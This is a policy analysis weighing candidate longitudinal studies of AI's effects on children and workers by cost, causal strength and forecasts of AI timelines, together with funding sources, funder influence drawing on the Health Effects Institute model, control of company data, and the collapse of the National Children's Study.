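Modules can reuse questions from such work. For example, in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked how often young people sought mental health advice from chatbots and how helpful they found it. But questionnaires miss much of what people are exposed to, since people can't report an algorithm they haven't noticed. ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) sensibly advises household surveys to ask only about AI that people know they are using, but this leaves out most of the "ambient" exposure that Parikh and colleagues describe.

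### Ten years of data on screens

A recent Scottish study shows that even a good cohort may reveal little about cause. *Screen Use and Emotional, Behavioral, and Social Development in Children* (McQuaid, Skafida and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Growing Up in Scotland cohort at ages 5, 10 and 15. Parents or children reported screen use outside school, and parents filled in a standard questionnaire about emotional and behavioural difficulties. The analysis included 3,786 children at age 5 and 2,598 at age 15.

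Children who spent more than five hours a day on screens at age five had 2.68 times the odds of above-average difficulties at age ten. If 10% of the comparison children had such difficulties, 23% of the heavy users would have them, with a plausible range of 12% to 39%. The association had disappeared by age 15, and it also disappeared when the researchers varied their analysis.

Fifteen-year-olds who played games for more than five hours a day were more likely to have difficulties than those who played for less than an hour. Teenagers who spent more than an hour a day on social media and messaging were less likely to have them. But the researchers measured use and difficulties at the same time, so they can't tell which led to the other. Unhappy teenagers may retreat into games, and teenagers with many friends have more people to message.

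In the Usher Institute's *Screen time not consistently linked to children's emotional and social development*, Bohee Lee, one of the researchers, concludes that focusing only on limiting screen time is unlikely to improve children's development meaningfully. The data cannot settle this causal claim. The researchers adjusted for the quality of the parent-child relationship, among other things. That adjustment is right if a strained relationship leads to more screen time. But if screen time strains the relationship, and the strain then causes emotional or social difficulties, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for.

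By contrast, *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, which combines many longitudinal studies, found that digital media use, especially social media use, was consistently associated with risks to children, though the associations were mostly small. For example, early adolescents whose social media use was one standard deviation higher had depression scores about 0.09 standard deviations higher. Dolan (2025), in *Study of 292,000 children finds screen use both predicts and follows emotional*, reports on a review of 117 longitudinal studies in which screen use slightly predicted later difficulties and difficulties also predicted later screen use. The waves in the Scottish analysis were five years apart, which is too long to separate these two directions.

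More frequent waves can at least establish whether a behavior or its suspected effect came first. According to Psychiatric News, ABCD researchers found that children who started using marijuana at 12 to 14 had, on average, shown early signs of psychosis before they started. Marijuana could not have caused those early signs, though it might still have made them worse.

The Scottish findings were also out of date when published. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a cohort study looking at screen use*, Andrew Whitehouse of the Kids Research Institute Australia praises the methods but says the paper describes "an early childhood that no longer exists". The children turned about five before tablets were common, so their early screen time was mostly television. Chatbots are changing faster than televisions did. If a cohort study recorded only "hours with AI", experts would probably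 disagree about cause again, though they would agree that the product had changed.

### The seven candidates

The first two costs in the table come from Generation New Era's price. The others are rough estimates, and some could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Candidate | Cost | Time to result | Strength on cause | Decisions served | Chief way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New birth or childhood cohort | $60 million over ten years | 3 years for early changes, 10 or more for adult abilities | Weak | AI companions, AI tutors | It describes old AI and leaves cause unclear |
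| Add-on modules | $3 million for three waves | 3 years | Weak, but better with tests from before ChatGPT | AI companions, AI tutors, support for workers | The existing cohort is the wrong age |
| Worker panel linked to payroll | $2 million a year | 3 years for pay, 10 for careers | Moderate, if similar firms adopt AI at different times | Support for workers | People vanish from the records when they change jobs |
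| Skill tests with AI switched off | $3 million a year | 2 years | Strong, if researchers randomise unaided practice | Relying on experts, speed of deployment | Employers won't release staff |
| Long randomised trial | $20 million over ten years | 1 to 2 years for early effects, 10 for lasting ones | Strong, on a narrow question | AI tutors | The comparison group uses other AI |
| Company logs linked to surveys | $3 million for a year | 1 year | Weak, unless the company randomises a feature | AI companions, speed of deployment | The company withdraws access |
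| Evaluation of a new law | $2 million for two years | 2 years | Moderate | AI companions | Researchers miss the baseline |

A new cohort could report its first changes fairly quickly. Yang, Furnes and colleagues recruited Norwegian children in 2023, saw them once a year for three waves and published *Screen Use and Children's Language Development From Ages 5 to 7 Years* in 2026.

The tests of professionals would need relatively few people. Researchers would recruit 1,000 doctors and 1,000 programmers, ask a randomly chosen half of each group to practise regularly without AI, then see who caught more planted errors in recorded examinations or in code. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each half, so these numbers would allow a separate answer for each profession even if some people dropped out. Paying all 2,000 people $150 an hour for six hours a year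 would cost $1.8 million a year, and writing and marking the tests might bring this to $3 million. A test without AI is itself practice, so frequent testing could preserve the skills that researchers expect to decline. Testing some people only at the end would show whether this had happened.

For the worker panel, the source of the pay data matters more than the number of interviews. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Employee Pay in the United Kingdom* (Schulz, Valizade and colleagues, 2025) studies AI and pay using data that match employees to their employers. Matching shows whether a worker's firm uses AI, which occupation alone does not. But payroll records from participating firms end when a worker leaves, so they would miss what happens next to people who lose their jobs, the group a government most wants to know about. Tax records would show their pay at the next employer. Linking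 the panel to tax records would require each worker's consent at the start, and the records would not show why someone changed jobs.

A trial that randomises schools needs more pupils than one that randomises individual pupils, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. Suppose researchers randomise 100 schools and test 100 pupils in each, and differences between schools account for 10% of the variation in scores. The 10,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 920 pupils randomised individually, enough to detect a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. Adding schools would improve the trial much more than adding pupils at each school. The estimate of $20 million assumes that pupils take tests together in class and that school and employment records supply most of the later results.

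Evaluating a law is cheap if researchers start before it takes effect. To detect a fall in loneliness of 0.06 standard deviations, they would need to survey about 3,600 teenagers in the state with the law and as many elsewhere, both before and after the law takes effect. This assumes a correlation of 0.6 between a teenager's two answers. If they surveyed different teenagers each time, they would need about 8,900 in each group for each survey. With either design, they could mistake the effect of something else that happened in that state in the same year for the effect of the law, so it helps to study several states whose laws start at different times.

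It is almost too late to collect a new baseline for New York's ban, but laws that pass in the 2027 sessions will offer better opportunities. Australia has already planned an evaluation of its minimum age for social media. Australia's online safety regulator has an academic advisory group for the evaluation, according to the declared interests of one of the Science Media Centre's experts.

Company logs can be the fastest source, since the company already holds the data and needs only users' consent and a survey. They also carry the greatest privacy risk. The ABCD Study shares its data without names, but it still contacted all its participants after a news report that outsiders had misused the data. A similar report about teenagers' conversations with chatbots could end a study, even if nobody was identifiable.

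### Rankings under three forecasts

The value formula gives how much a study's information must be worth, in each year someone could use it, to cover the study's cost. The table below uses three closing rates from the forecasts discussed earlier. The short forecast is 35% a year, the low end of Lifland and colleagues' range for 2027. The middle forecast is 16%, which gives an even chance of closing by about the end of 2030, and the long forecast is Erdil's 5%. The table assumes that transformative AI closes every question, and it counts only each study's main result, which for the cohort and the trial is the ten-year result.

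| Candidate | Cost to main result | Years to main result | Value needed per year: short | Middling | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cohort | $60 million | 10 | $2,400 million | $65 million | $5.3 million |
| Long randomised trial | $20 million | 10 | $800 million | $22 million | $1.8 million |
| Worker panel | $6 million | 3 | $11.8 million | $1.9 million | $0.4 million |
| Skill tests | $6 million | 2 | $7.6 million | $1.6 million | $0.3 million |
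| Add-on modules | $3 million | 3 | $5.9 million | $1.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Company logs with surveys | $3 million | 1 | $2.5 million | $0.7 million | $0.2 million |
| Evaluation of a new law | $2 million | 2 | $2.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |

In the AI companion example, the ten-year study's information was worth $108 million a year to one legislature. A new cohort that produced equally valuable information would cover its cost under the middling and long forecasts, but would come nowhere near doing so under the short one. The two-year study's information was worth $31.5 million a year, which is more than any of the five faster candidates would need to cover its cost under any forecast. For those five, errors in the cost estimates matter less than whether the results would change a decision.

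The order below is a judgement for a funder with an AI strategy budget who cares most about whether people can still check AI systems and how fast companies should deploy them. The numbers alone are not enough to rank the studies, because a cheap study may provide little evidence about cause or inform an unimportant decision.

| Rank | Short | Middling | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skill tests | Skill tests | Add-on modules |
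| 2 | Company logs | Add-on modules | Skill tests |
| 3 | Evaluation of laws | Evaluation of laws | Long randomised trial |
| 4 | Add-on modules | Company logs | New cohort |
| 5 | Worker panel | Worker panel | Evaluation of laws |
| 6 | Long randomised trial | Long randomised trial | Worker panel |
| 7 | New cohort | New cohort | Company logs |

Under the short forecast, a result in 2028 may already be late, and a question has only an 18% chance of still being open in the fourth year. Skill tests rank first because they inform the decision that matters most just before transformative AI arrives, and randomised practice would give a clear answer. Company logs rank second because they could show within a year how people cope when a system they rely on is withdrawn or changed. Most results from add-on modules would arrive too late.

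Under the middle forecast, a question has an even chance of still being open in the fourth year, so modules move up to second place. Unlike company logs, they cover people who don't use AI as well as those who do. The trial and the cohort still rank near the bottom, though a trial's early results would be useful.

If transformative AI is decades away, slow effects become the most important ones to find. Modules added to existing studies take first place because they can draw on measurements from before ChatGPT and continue for as long as those studies do. The trial and the cohort move ahead of the evaluation of laws, which would miss effects that build up over a whole childhood. Company logs drop to last place because few products or agreements with companies are likely to last ten years.

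Skill tests rank first or second under all three forecasts. Modules always rank above a worker panel, mostly because they can inform several decisions for less money. A long trial always ranks above a new cohort because it costs about a third as much and gives stronger evidence about cause. A funder who cares only about children would drop the skill tests and the worker panel, but the order of the remaining studies would not change.

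A funder could combine the four candidates that are cheapest to complete. Modules, a year of linked logs and the evaluation of one law would cost $8 million together, and two years of skill tests would add $6 million. The $14 million total is less than a quarter of the price of a new cohort.

### The case for a new cohort

A new cohort may be worth funding despite its low ranking, because existing studies leave a gap in age. A child who is seven today is much too young for ABCD, whose members are about 19 or 20, and too old for Generation New Era, whose members will not turn seven until 2033. The NLSY27 will start with young people approaching working age. The gap matters because today's seven-year-olds may be among the last children researchers can test before most of them use chatbots. AIR's AI Century Study could fill the gap in the United States if it recruits these children soon.

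Many cohorts are also too small to study unusual kinds of use. Suppose 2% of fifteen-year-olds treat a chatbot as their closest friend. A study the size of the Scottish one at that age would include 52 of them, and researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations between them and the rest. A study with 30,000 participants would include 600, and researchers could detect differences of at least 0.12.

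A ten-minute module can't measure AI use well because it has no room for records of which model a child used, samples of unaided writing and a separate questionnaire for parents. Researchers could design a new study around those measurements from the first visit, but they would have to drop something else from an older study to make space.

The people who run and fund cohort studies accept that rapid change can justify starting a new one. Pasco Fearon, a co-director of Generation New Era, argues in the University of Cambridge's announcement that the past decade has transformed the conditions in which families raise children. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which began its last cohort in 1997, justifies adding a new one by citing technological advances and changing social norms since then. The ESRC, the British research council that funds Generation New Era, aims to start a new cohort only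 once every 25 years but makes an exception for periods of very rapid social change (ESRC, 2025).

The price is easier to justify if transformative AI would leave some questions about childhood open. If there is a 50% chance that it would, the middling closing rate falls from 16% to about 8%, and the information from a $60 million cohort would need to be worth $12 million a year instead of $65 million. Under the short forecast, with the same 50% chance, the information would still need to be worth about $87 million a year.

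A funder who accepts this argument should start with children of about eight or nine rather than babies. Nora Volkow, who conceived ABCD, first considered recruiting during pregnancy, but chose nine- and ten-year-olds because marijuana was becoming legal and "we did not have the luxury of time". Starting at that age would produce results about AI eight or nine years sooner. It would miss early childhood, but Generation New Era will cover that in Britain anyway. The funder could also recruit a few thousand of the children through schools already taking part in randomised trials of AI tutors, so that researchers in 2037 would know that chance had determined part of those children's exposure.

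## Finding funders and guarding against their interests

At $60 million, a ten-year cohort study costs an average of $500,000 a month. Most grants now available for research on AI and people would pay for a few days or months of that. Some funders could afford all ten years, but almost none have committed money to a cohort study of AI.

### Public agencies

The Children and Media Research Advancement (CAMRA) Act of 2022 directs the U.S. health secretary to support research on how technology, including AI, affects children, and it explicitly covers long-term effects. An earlier version of the bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1367* (2019), would have authorised $15 million a year for three years and then $25 million a year for two. That $95 million would have more than paid for a ten-year cohort. But the law that passed, now in the U.S. Code, authorises no specific sum and requires the research only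 "as appropriate".

Congress provided $15 million for the first year, according to the Office of Senator Susan Collins' *Bill to Support Research on Technology's Impact on Children Signed into Law*. Two years later, NIH's *Addressing the Impacts of Technology and Digital Media* (2024) set out a research agenda that includes longitudinal studies, overlapping age cohorts and work on children who use AI for their homework. Funding has not kept up with that agenda. NIH's *Notice of Intent to Publish a Funding Opportunity Announcement* forecasts $3 million for new grants on technology and children, starting in April 2027. NIH had expected to invite applications in March 2026 but had not done so by mid-May.

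NIH could afford far more. Its 2026 budget is $47.2 billion, almost 16,000 times the forecast, and it is offering up to $223 million to extend the ABCD Study. But its purpose is to improve health, so a cohort study of AI would have to compete with research on cancer and dementia. A study of children's loneliness would be easier to justify to NIH than a study of programmers' careers.

Public money also carries political risk. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an American association that lobbies for social science, reports that the president proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 40%, but Congress raised it by 0.9%. Congress also kept the budget of the Institute of Education Sciences, the education department's research agency, almost level at $790 million. But the agency had lost grants and staff when the administration tried to close the department.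 A funder who relies on a public partner should check that the agency still has the staff to run the study, as well as the budget.

Senators seem most comfortable with studies that already exist. According to AERA's *Senate Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2026 Bill*, a Senate committee encouraged NIH's child health institute to maintain longitudinal studies such as the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. This is another reason to start with add-on modules, because it is easier to ask an agency to add ten minutes to a study that Congress likes than to ask for a new one.

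In Britain, UKRI's £42.8 million for Generation New Era shows that it will pay for a cohort, though that one was not designed around AI. The £2.5 million fund on AI and learning covers the right subject but is too small to pay for a cohort. The European Research Council's largest grants normally provide up to €10 million over six years, enough for a small cohort's first few waves. The council judges proposals on scientific excellence alone, so applicants get no credit for answering a question that a legislature has asked.

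### Private foundations and research institutes

The largest private source is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. In October 2025 it committed $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. A cohort study of children or young workers could fit under education or work, and would use 12% of the money.

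In practice the money is much more scattered. Each foundation makes its own grants, such as the $10 million described in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, and the coalition also runs a pooled fund. In that fund's first awards, 12 organisations received $500,000 each and one received $3 million (Griffin, 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*). The coalition set aside another $10 million for an open call. Its commitment ends in 2030, when a cohort study that started in 2027 would have been running for three years.

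Humanity AI also has an interest in the results. AP's *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence* describes the coalition's aim as reducing wealthy AI developers' control over the technology. The coalition may therefore find evidence of harm more useful than evidence that chatbots are harmless. It has no product to protect, so its conflict of interest is weaker than a company's, but studies it funds need the same safeguards.

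AIR avoids outside pressure for now by paying for the AI Century Study itself, which it does to further its mission as a research organisation. It promises to disclose any later funding and to protect its independence in any partnership. AIR also says it did not design the study to evaluate any single AI tool, company or product. This gives companies less reason to interfere, but it could make the findings less useful to a legislature deciding which features to ban. One compromise would be to record product features and publish results about them without naming the products.

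### AI companies

OpenAI has announced three relevant sets of grants. In December 2025 it offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI (2025)). More than 1,000 people or teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025). At $100,000 each, the money would have paid for only 20 grants. The company wanted datasets, tests and insights that could improve its own safety work and help the field.

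OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million, in grants of up to $1 million each, for research on people aged 13 to 17. Its stated aims are to improve products for teenagers and to answer questions facing regulators. Applicants must disclose conflicts of interest, and the selection criteria include whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, even ones unfavourable to AI companies.

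Several other terms weaken that commitment. OpenAI's own experts and advisers choose the projects. They may prefer research on ChatGPT, and they consider how well a proposal complements OpenAI's internal research. OpenAI strongly encourages researchers to publish but doesn't require it. Researchers must send a progress update, with early findings where appropriate, in the first quarter of 2027, only a few months after learning they have won. This schedule suits a quick survey much better than a longitudinal study.

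SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) criticises the timing of OpenAI's grants. OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with study tools and parental notifications, on 18 August 2026. It opened grant applications on 8 September, the day the release was due to finish in Australia, the last market. The grants therefore came too late to pay for a baseline. A company knows its launch dates months ahead, so a funder negotiating with one should ask for baseline money before the next launch.

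The terms of OpenAI's third commitment are better. In November 2026 the company gave $2 million to an international research network on AI and children to develop shared measurement tools. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* reports that the network's charter leaves researchers in control of their conclusions and provides for publishing negative and inconclusive findings. Shared tools would let researchers compare any cohort study's results with those from other countries.

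Anthropic's grants are smaller. Its Economic Futures Program offered economists $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credit for its models, for studies they could finish in under six months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic also plans "longitudinal datasets" on how people use AI for work. These datasets track use of the product over time, which is valuable, but they do not follow the same people.

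Comparable commitments from the other large companies are hard to find. Google's charitable arm announced a $20 million fund in 2023 for universities and think tanks studying AI's effects, including how it affects work. Meta has given academics access to social media data, but neither Meta nor Microsoft seems to have announced a fund for long studies of people who use AI.

### Foundations that own shares in AI companies

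The OpenAI Foundation could pay for several cohorts. It has committed an initial $250 million to research on AI's economic effects, help for displaced workers and new ways to share AI's economic gains, according to NDTV. It says it is acting because "the window to get this right is shorter than we're used to". The foundation is also interested in simulations of how economies might change, and researchers could check their accuracy against data from a panel of workers.

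WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* reports that the foundation has promised to give away $1 billion within a year, partly to reduce AI's effects on jobs and on children's mental health. It has also pledged $25 billion with no deadline. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024. The foundation will need many large projects quickly, so a team with a well-designed ten-year study has a good reason to approach it now.

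The foundation also has far more money at stake in the results than it gives in grants. In 2025 it owned 26% of OpenAI, a stake then worth $130 billion. A finding that reduced the company's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1.3 billion, five times its whole commitment on economic effects. Its board also controls the company. If the foundation irrevocably transferred a study's money to an independent body, it could no longer cut off funding over an unfavorable result, but it would still have influence over which study to fund.

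### What the grants would buy

| Source | Largest grant | Time it would pay for a $60 million cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, economic effects | $50,000 | 3 days |
| OpenAI, mental health | $100,000 | 6 days |
| OpenAI, teenagers | $1 million | 2 months |
| OpenAI, children's research network | $2 million | 4 months |
| Humanity AI's pooled fund, first awards | $3 million | 6 months |
| NIH, technology and children | $3 million, if one team won it all | 6 months |

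These grants suit the shorter studies better. OpenAI's largest grant for research on teenagers would pay for one wave of an add-on module with 12,000 people, and two such grants would pay for an evaluation of a new law. A team could build a cohort from many small grants, but it would spend much of its time applying for them. OpenAI caps overheads at 10% of its grants for research on teenagers, so a university would have to find other money for much of the administration a cohort needs.

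### How funders influence research

American cigarette companies showed how a funder can mislead the public without faking any results. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised to investigate whether smoking was harmful. It gave scientists roughly $300 million over four decades. An advisory board of respected scientists chose most of the projects, and researchers were free to publish.

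The Council for Tobacco Research influenced science mainly through its choice of questions. It spent much of its money on the basic biology of cancer and on other possible causes, such as heredity, rather than on what cigarettes did to smokers. The tobacco companies' lawyers also chose "special projects" without the advisory board, often to produce evidence or witnesses for court cases. The companies could then cite this research as a sign that whether smoking caused disease was still an open question. The council closed in the late 1990s under legal settlements with American states.

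Freedom to publish would not have prevented this, and it would not prevent an AI company from doing something similar. A company could pay for excellent studies of parental controls and AI literacy but none of dependence. OpenAI's call doesn't have this fault, since its topics include friendships, resilience and social skills. But outsiders can judge the balance only if OpenAI publishes which projects it chose.

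Industry funding is associated with favourable results in other fields too. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that industry-funded studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. The industry-funded studies were no worse on standard measures of quality, so the difference may come from choices that those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. An AI company could similarly compare two versions of its chatbot without comparing either to having no chatbot.

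The gap was wider in a 2013 analysis of research reviews on sugary drinks and weight gain. Ten of 12 conclusions by researchers without industry ties linked the drinks to weight gain, compared with one of six by researchers with ties. These numbers are small, and companies may choose researchers who already doubt the harm. This is still a concern for funders, because a company can influence the results just by choosing sceptical researchers.

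In the AI companion example, the ten-year study missed real harm 20% of the time and had an expected value of sample information (EVSI) of $108 million a year. If a company's influence raised the miss rate to 50%, and the study still correctly identified harmless companions 80% of the time, the EVSI would fall to $18 million. It would reach zero at a miss rate of 56%. At 70%, if the legislature still trusted the study and acted on its results, society would be $42 million a year worse off than with no study.

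Selective publication is easier to guard against. If a company publishes only reassuring results, it will mislead legislators who don't know about the other studies. But if researchers publicly register every study before it starts, including its comparison groups and main outcomes, legislators can notice when a study goes unpublished.

A company can pay for research without choosing it, as vehicle makers have done for over 40 years. AI companies can fairly argue that they have money and data that nobody else has. OpenAI's $5 million for research on teenagers is more than the funding NIH forecasts for research on children and all digital technology. Refusing company money on principle could leave many questions unstudied while the youngest users grow up.

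### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston funds research on air pollution, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the world's vehicle makers. In 1977, Congress required vehicle makers to test how emissions affected health. Greenbaum (2022) recalls in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* that the agency and the industry were producing "dueling, defensive science". They set up the institute together in 1980.

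EPA provides half of the core funds of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), according to the agency's *Grantee Research Project Results*. The table below covers a study from start to finish, using Greenbaum's account, HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies* and the award record on HigherGov, a website that republishes data on federal grants.

| Step | Who does it | What sponsors can do |
|---|---|---|
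| Choose the board | The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on it | Both sides must accept it |
| Appoint a Research Committee and a Review Committee | The board | Nothing; their employees cannot serve |
| Set priorities | HEI, in a plan every five years | Say what they need to know |
| Invite proposals | HEI and its Research Committee | Comment on a draft |
| Choose studies | Outside experts assess them, the Research Committee selects, and the board checks the process and approves | Nothing |
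| Oversee studies | The Research Committee | Occasionally lend an expert for a site visit |
| Review the results | Outside experts, then the Review Committee | Nothing, for an ordinary study |
| Publish | HEI, with the Review Committee's commentary | Nothing |

The separate Review Committee matters because people who chose a study have a reason to think well of it. Researchers can publish in journals freely but must also give HEI a full report of every analysis, including those that found nothing. HEI takes no position on policy because its board fears that if HEI backed a pollution limit, people would read every later result as support for that limit.

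This system has been tested on a long study that industry disliked. In 1993, Harvard researchers who had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years reported higher death rates in the more polluted ones. When the EPA proposed stricter limits on fine particles, industry groups demanded the data, which included confidential health information. Harvard gave HEI access instead. HEI selected an independent team, which reanalysed the data and confirmed the main finding in 2000, even though vehicle makers were paying half of HEI's core costs.

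Other evidence is weaker. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 report by the US government's auditors, found that both EPA and industry officials considered HEI's work credible and objective, but these officials worked for HEI's sponsors. The EPA also rated at least 44% of the research highly relevant to current policy, so up to 56% may have been less relevant. The work was also slow, and by then HEI had finished only four of the 49 projects it had started.

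### What would carry over to AI

An institute studying AI's effects on people could adopt HEI's committees almost unchanged. Companies would comment on draft calls for proposals, because they know what their products do and what they plan to release. Independent scientists would choose the studies, and different scientists would review them. The institute would publish everything. OpenAI could apply most of these rules to its next round of grants by having an outside committee select the studies and by requiring publication.

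HEI has already extended its model to a second industry. HEI Energy's *Our mission* describes a programme on oil and gas, with money from government, industry and foundations, and a board with no ties to sponsors. Adding foundations would be especially sensible for AI, because governments have their own interests. The British government, for example, has promised AI tutors to schools and might not welcome a study that found them harmful. Having three kinds of sponsor would also mean that no single kind could close the institute by withdrawing its money.

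The five-year plan would be too slow for an AI institute. At Patel's closing rate of 16% a year, a question in the plan would have only a 42% chance of still being open when the next plan began. HEI expects to issue one call for proposals a year, and an AI institute could revise its priorities just as often while protecting funding for cohorts already under way.

HEI's budget is also small for this purpose. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million. The current grant, for 2025 to 2030, is $15 million, or $3 million a year. If industry matches it, the core budget is $6 million a year, the same as the cohort's cost. An AI institute of that size could fund only one cohort, or the cheaper studies ranked highest earlier.

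The companies' reason for joining is the hardest part to copy. Vehicle makers had a legal duty to study their emissions, so they had reason to share the cost of research that regulators would believe. AI companies have no equally broad duty. California's new law on assessing risks to children could partly substitute for one if the state let companies meet some of their obligations by paying into an independent institute.

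Under a compulsory levy, companies would have to pay for research regardless of its findings. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary contributions with a levy that the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth of it funds research through UKRI. That is about £20 million a year, roughly four times the yearly cost of the cohort. But a levy needs legislation, and a funder who waited for it would miss the chance to collect baseline data. It makes more sense to start with voluntary money under HEI's rules and replace it if a levy passes.

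### Who controls the data

HEI does not solve the problem of companies controlling the data researchers need, which is much worse for AI. A scientist can measure exhaust beside a road without asking a vehicle maker, but what people say to a chatbot is stored on the company's servers. Even a company that gives no money to a study can influence it by deciding who sees the data, which months of data they see and when access ends.

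Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes an unusually open arrangement in which, in spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. The teams could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for user privacy, information that might help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy.

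The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received categories with the percentage of conversations in each. They never saw the conversations themselves. To check their wording, they first tried the questions on a public collection of chats, which contains more casual and creative use than the real data. Some questions that worked well on the public chats produced misleading categories on the real data, and nobody outside Anthropic could find such errors by reading the conversations. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards. This affected less than 5% of conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which categories were involved.

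The privacy protections are reasonable, and Imperial College London audited them. But the company's right to review findings for accuracy may be a weakness, because a company and a researcher can honestly disagree about whether a user is "dependent". A better rule would let the company publish its objection beside the finding, much as HEI publishes its reviewers' commentary, but would not let it ask for a change.

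The pilot's main limitation for a decade-long study is that researchers cannot link its percentages to individual people. They could learn that 3% of conversations were about loneliness, but not whether those users were lonelier two years later. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not decided whether it can expand the work. A cohort study would need a different agreement, in which participants consent to the company releasing their records.

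Social media research shows what can go wrong when researchers depend on a company for data. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. Some researchers had already based work on it. The omission was apparently a mistake, but outsiders struggled to detect it because Facebook controlled the only complete copy. In 2024, Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists had used for years to track what spread on its platforms.

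A funder can reduce these risks by putting the terms in a contract before the baseline. The company should promise access for a fixed number of years and send a copy of the agreed records to an independent custodian at each wave, so that the earlier data survive if the company later ends access. HEI played a similar role when it gave a team access to Harvard's confidential records without making them public. The contract should also require the company to report which model version each participant used and whether it had placed them in an experiment, because participants cannot see this themselves.

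Participants can supply much of the remaining data. European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and several chatbots let users download their conversations. Researchers could ask participants to download theirs once a year and use software on their own devices to remove names before sharing anything. The company would have no say in who took part or what the researchers asked. Some people would forget or refuse, and others might delete embarrassing conversations first, so researchers would need to compare those who shared their data with those who did not.

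Legislators could also make access compulsory. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to the public. Legislators did not write it with chatbots in mind, so a funder should check which AI products it covers before relying on it. Digital Watch's *G7 agrees on the first common principles on protecting children online* reports that G7 digital ministers have called for better access to data on children's well-being. Their principles create no right to the data, so researchers starting a cohort in 2027 will probably still have to negotiate with each company.

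## Keeping a study funded for ten years

Sponsors who agree to pay for a cohort study in 2027 may have stopped paying by 2036. Public research grants often last five years, and a government can cut them before they end. NIH is offering money to extend the ABCD Study, but even that is "contingent upon annual appropriations", so Congress could reduce it in any year. A ten-year study with grants like these needs at least one renewal and depends on about ten annual budgets.

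### The US National Children's Study

The best-known failure is the National Children's Study, which Congress called for in the Children's Health Act of 2000. NIH planned to follow 100,000 children from the womb to age 21 and examine how chemicals, family life and other factors affected their health. *US cancels plan to study 100 000 children from “womb” to age 21* (McCarthy, 2014) reports that the study was allocated more than $1.3 billion. NIH cancelled it in December 2014, before the main phase had begun. A pilot had enrolled about 5,700 children, according to The Scientist's *NIH Study Canceled*, so the allocation came to roughly $230,000 per child enrolled.

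The planners of the National Children's Study disagreed early on about whom to recruit. Some wanted a random sample of American households, so the results would apply to the whole country. Others, mostly doctors and clinical researchers, wanted to recruit at prenatal clinics near their own workplaces because it would be easier. According to Undark's *The Death of the National Children's Study*, settling the argument took two years and $1 million, and the random sample won in 2004. The plan also included 25,000 children whose mothers would join before becoming pregnant, so staff had to find women at home who might soon have a baby. The pilot began recruiting in 2009. Finding families through their households was slower and more expensive than planned, according to the National Academies' *The National Children's Study 2014* (2014), and the managers eventually switched to clinics.

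At the same time, the estimated cost of the whole study rose from just under $3 billion in 2001 to more than $7 billion in 2008. At $7 billion, each child would have cost about $3,300 a year, close to the figure for ABCD, so the higher estimate was probably realistic and the original far too low. Peter Scheidt, the study's first director, told Undark that he had been told to keep quoting the old estimate in public. When the new one came out in 2009, a Senate committee called the concealment "a serious breach of trust", and Scheidt and his boss lost their jobs.

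Unreliable funding had already slowed the work, and eight years after Congress called for the study, nobody had collected any data. The Bush administration left the study out of its proposed budgets from 2006 to 2008, and supporters in Congress kept it going with sums that varied from year to year. The managers delayed the research plan by two years because they didn't know whether they could pay the pilot centres.

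The study's new director, Steven Hirschfeld, dropped its hypotheses in 2010 and redefined it as general data collection. In 2012 his office announced that four research firms would replace the university teams that had recruited the families. Nigel Paneth, who ran one of the centres, thought dropping the hypotheses was the main reason the study failed. A National Academies panel disagreed with him about the hypotheses but strongly criticized how NIH was running the study. Paneth's argument is stronger for a study of AI, because researchers need a specific question to know which features of a chatbot to record.

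The plan's technology was also out of date by 2014. COSSA's *NIH Discontinues the National Children's Study* lists four findings by the working group that NIH asked to review the study: its aims were unlikely to produce meaningful insights, its sampling design was too complex and still incomplete, its team and many committees were poorly suited to the job, and it did not use new biological knowledge or new technologies. Technology was probably the least important of the four causes, since a study that had started on time would have had children to measure with the new tools.

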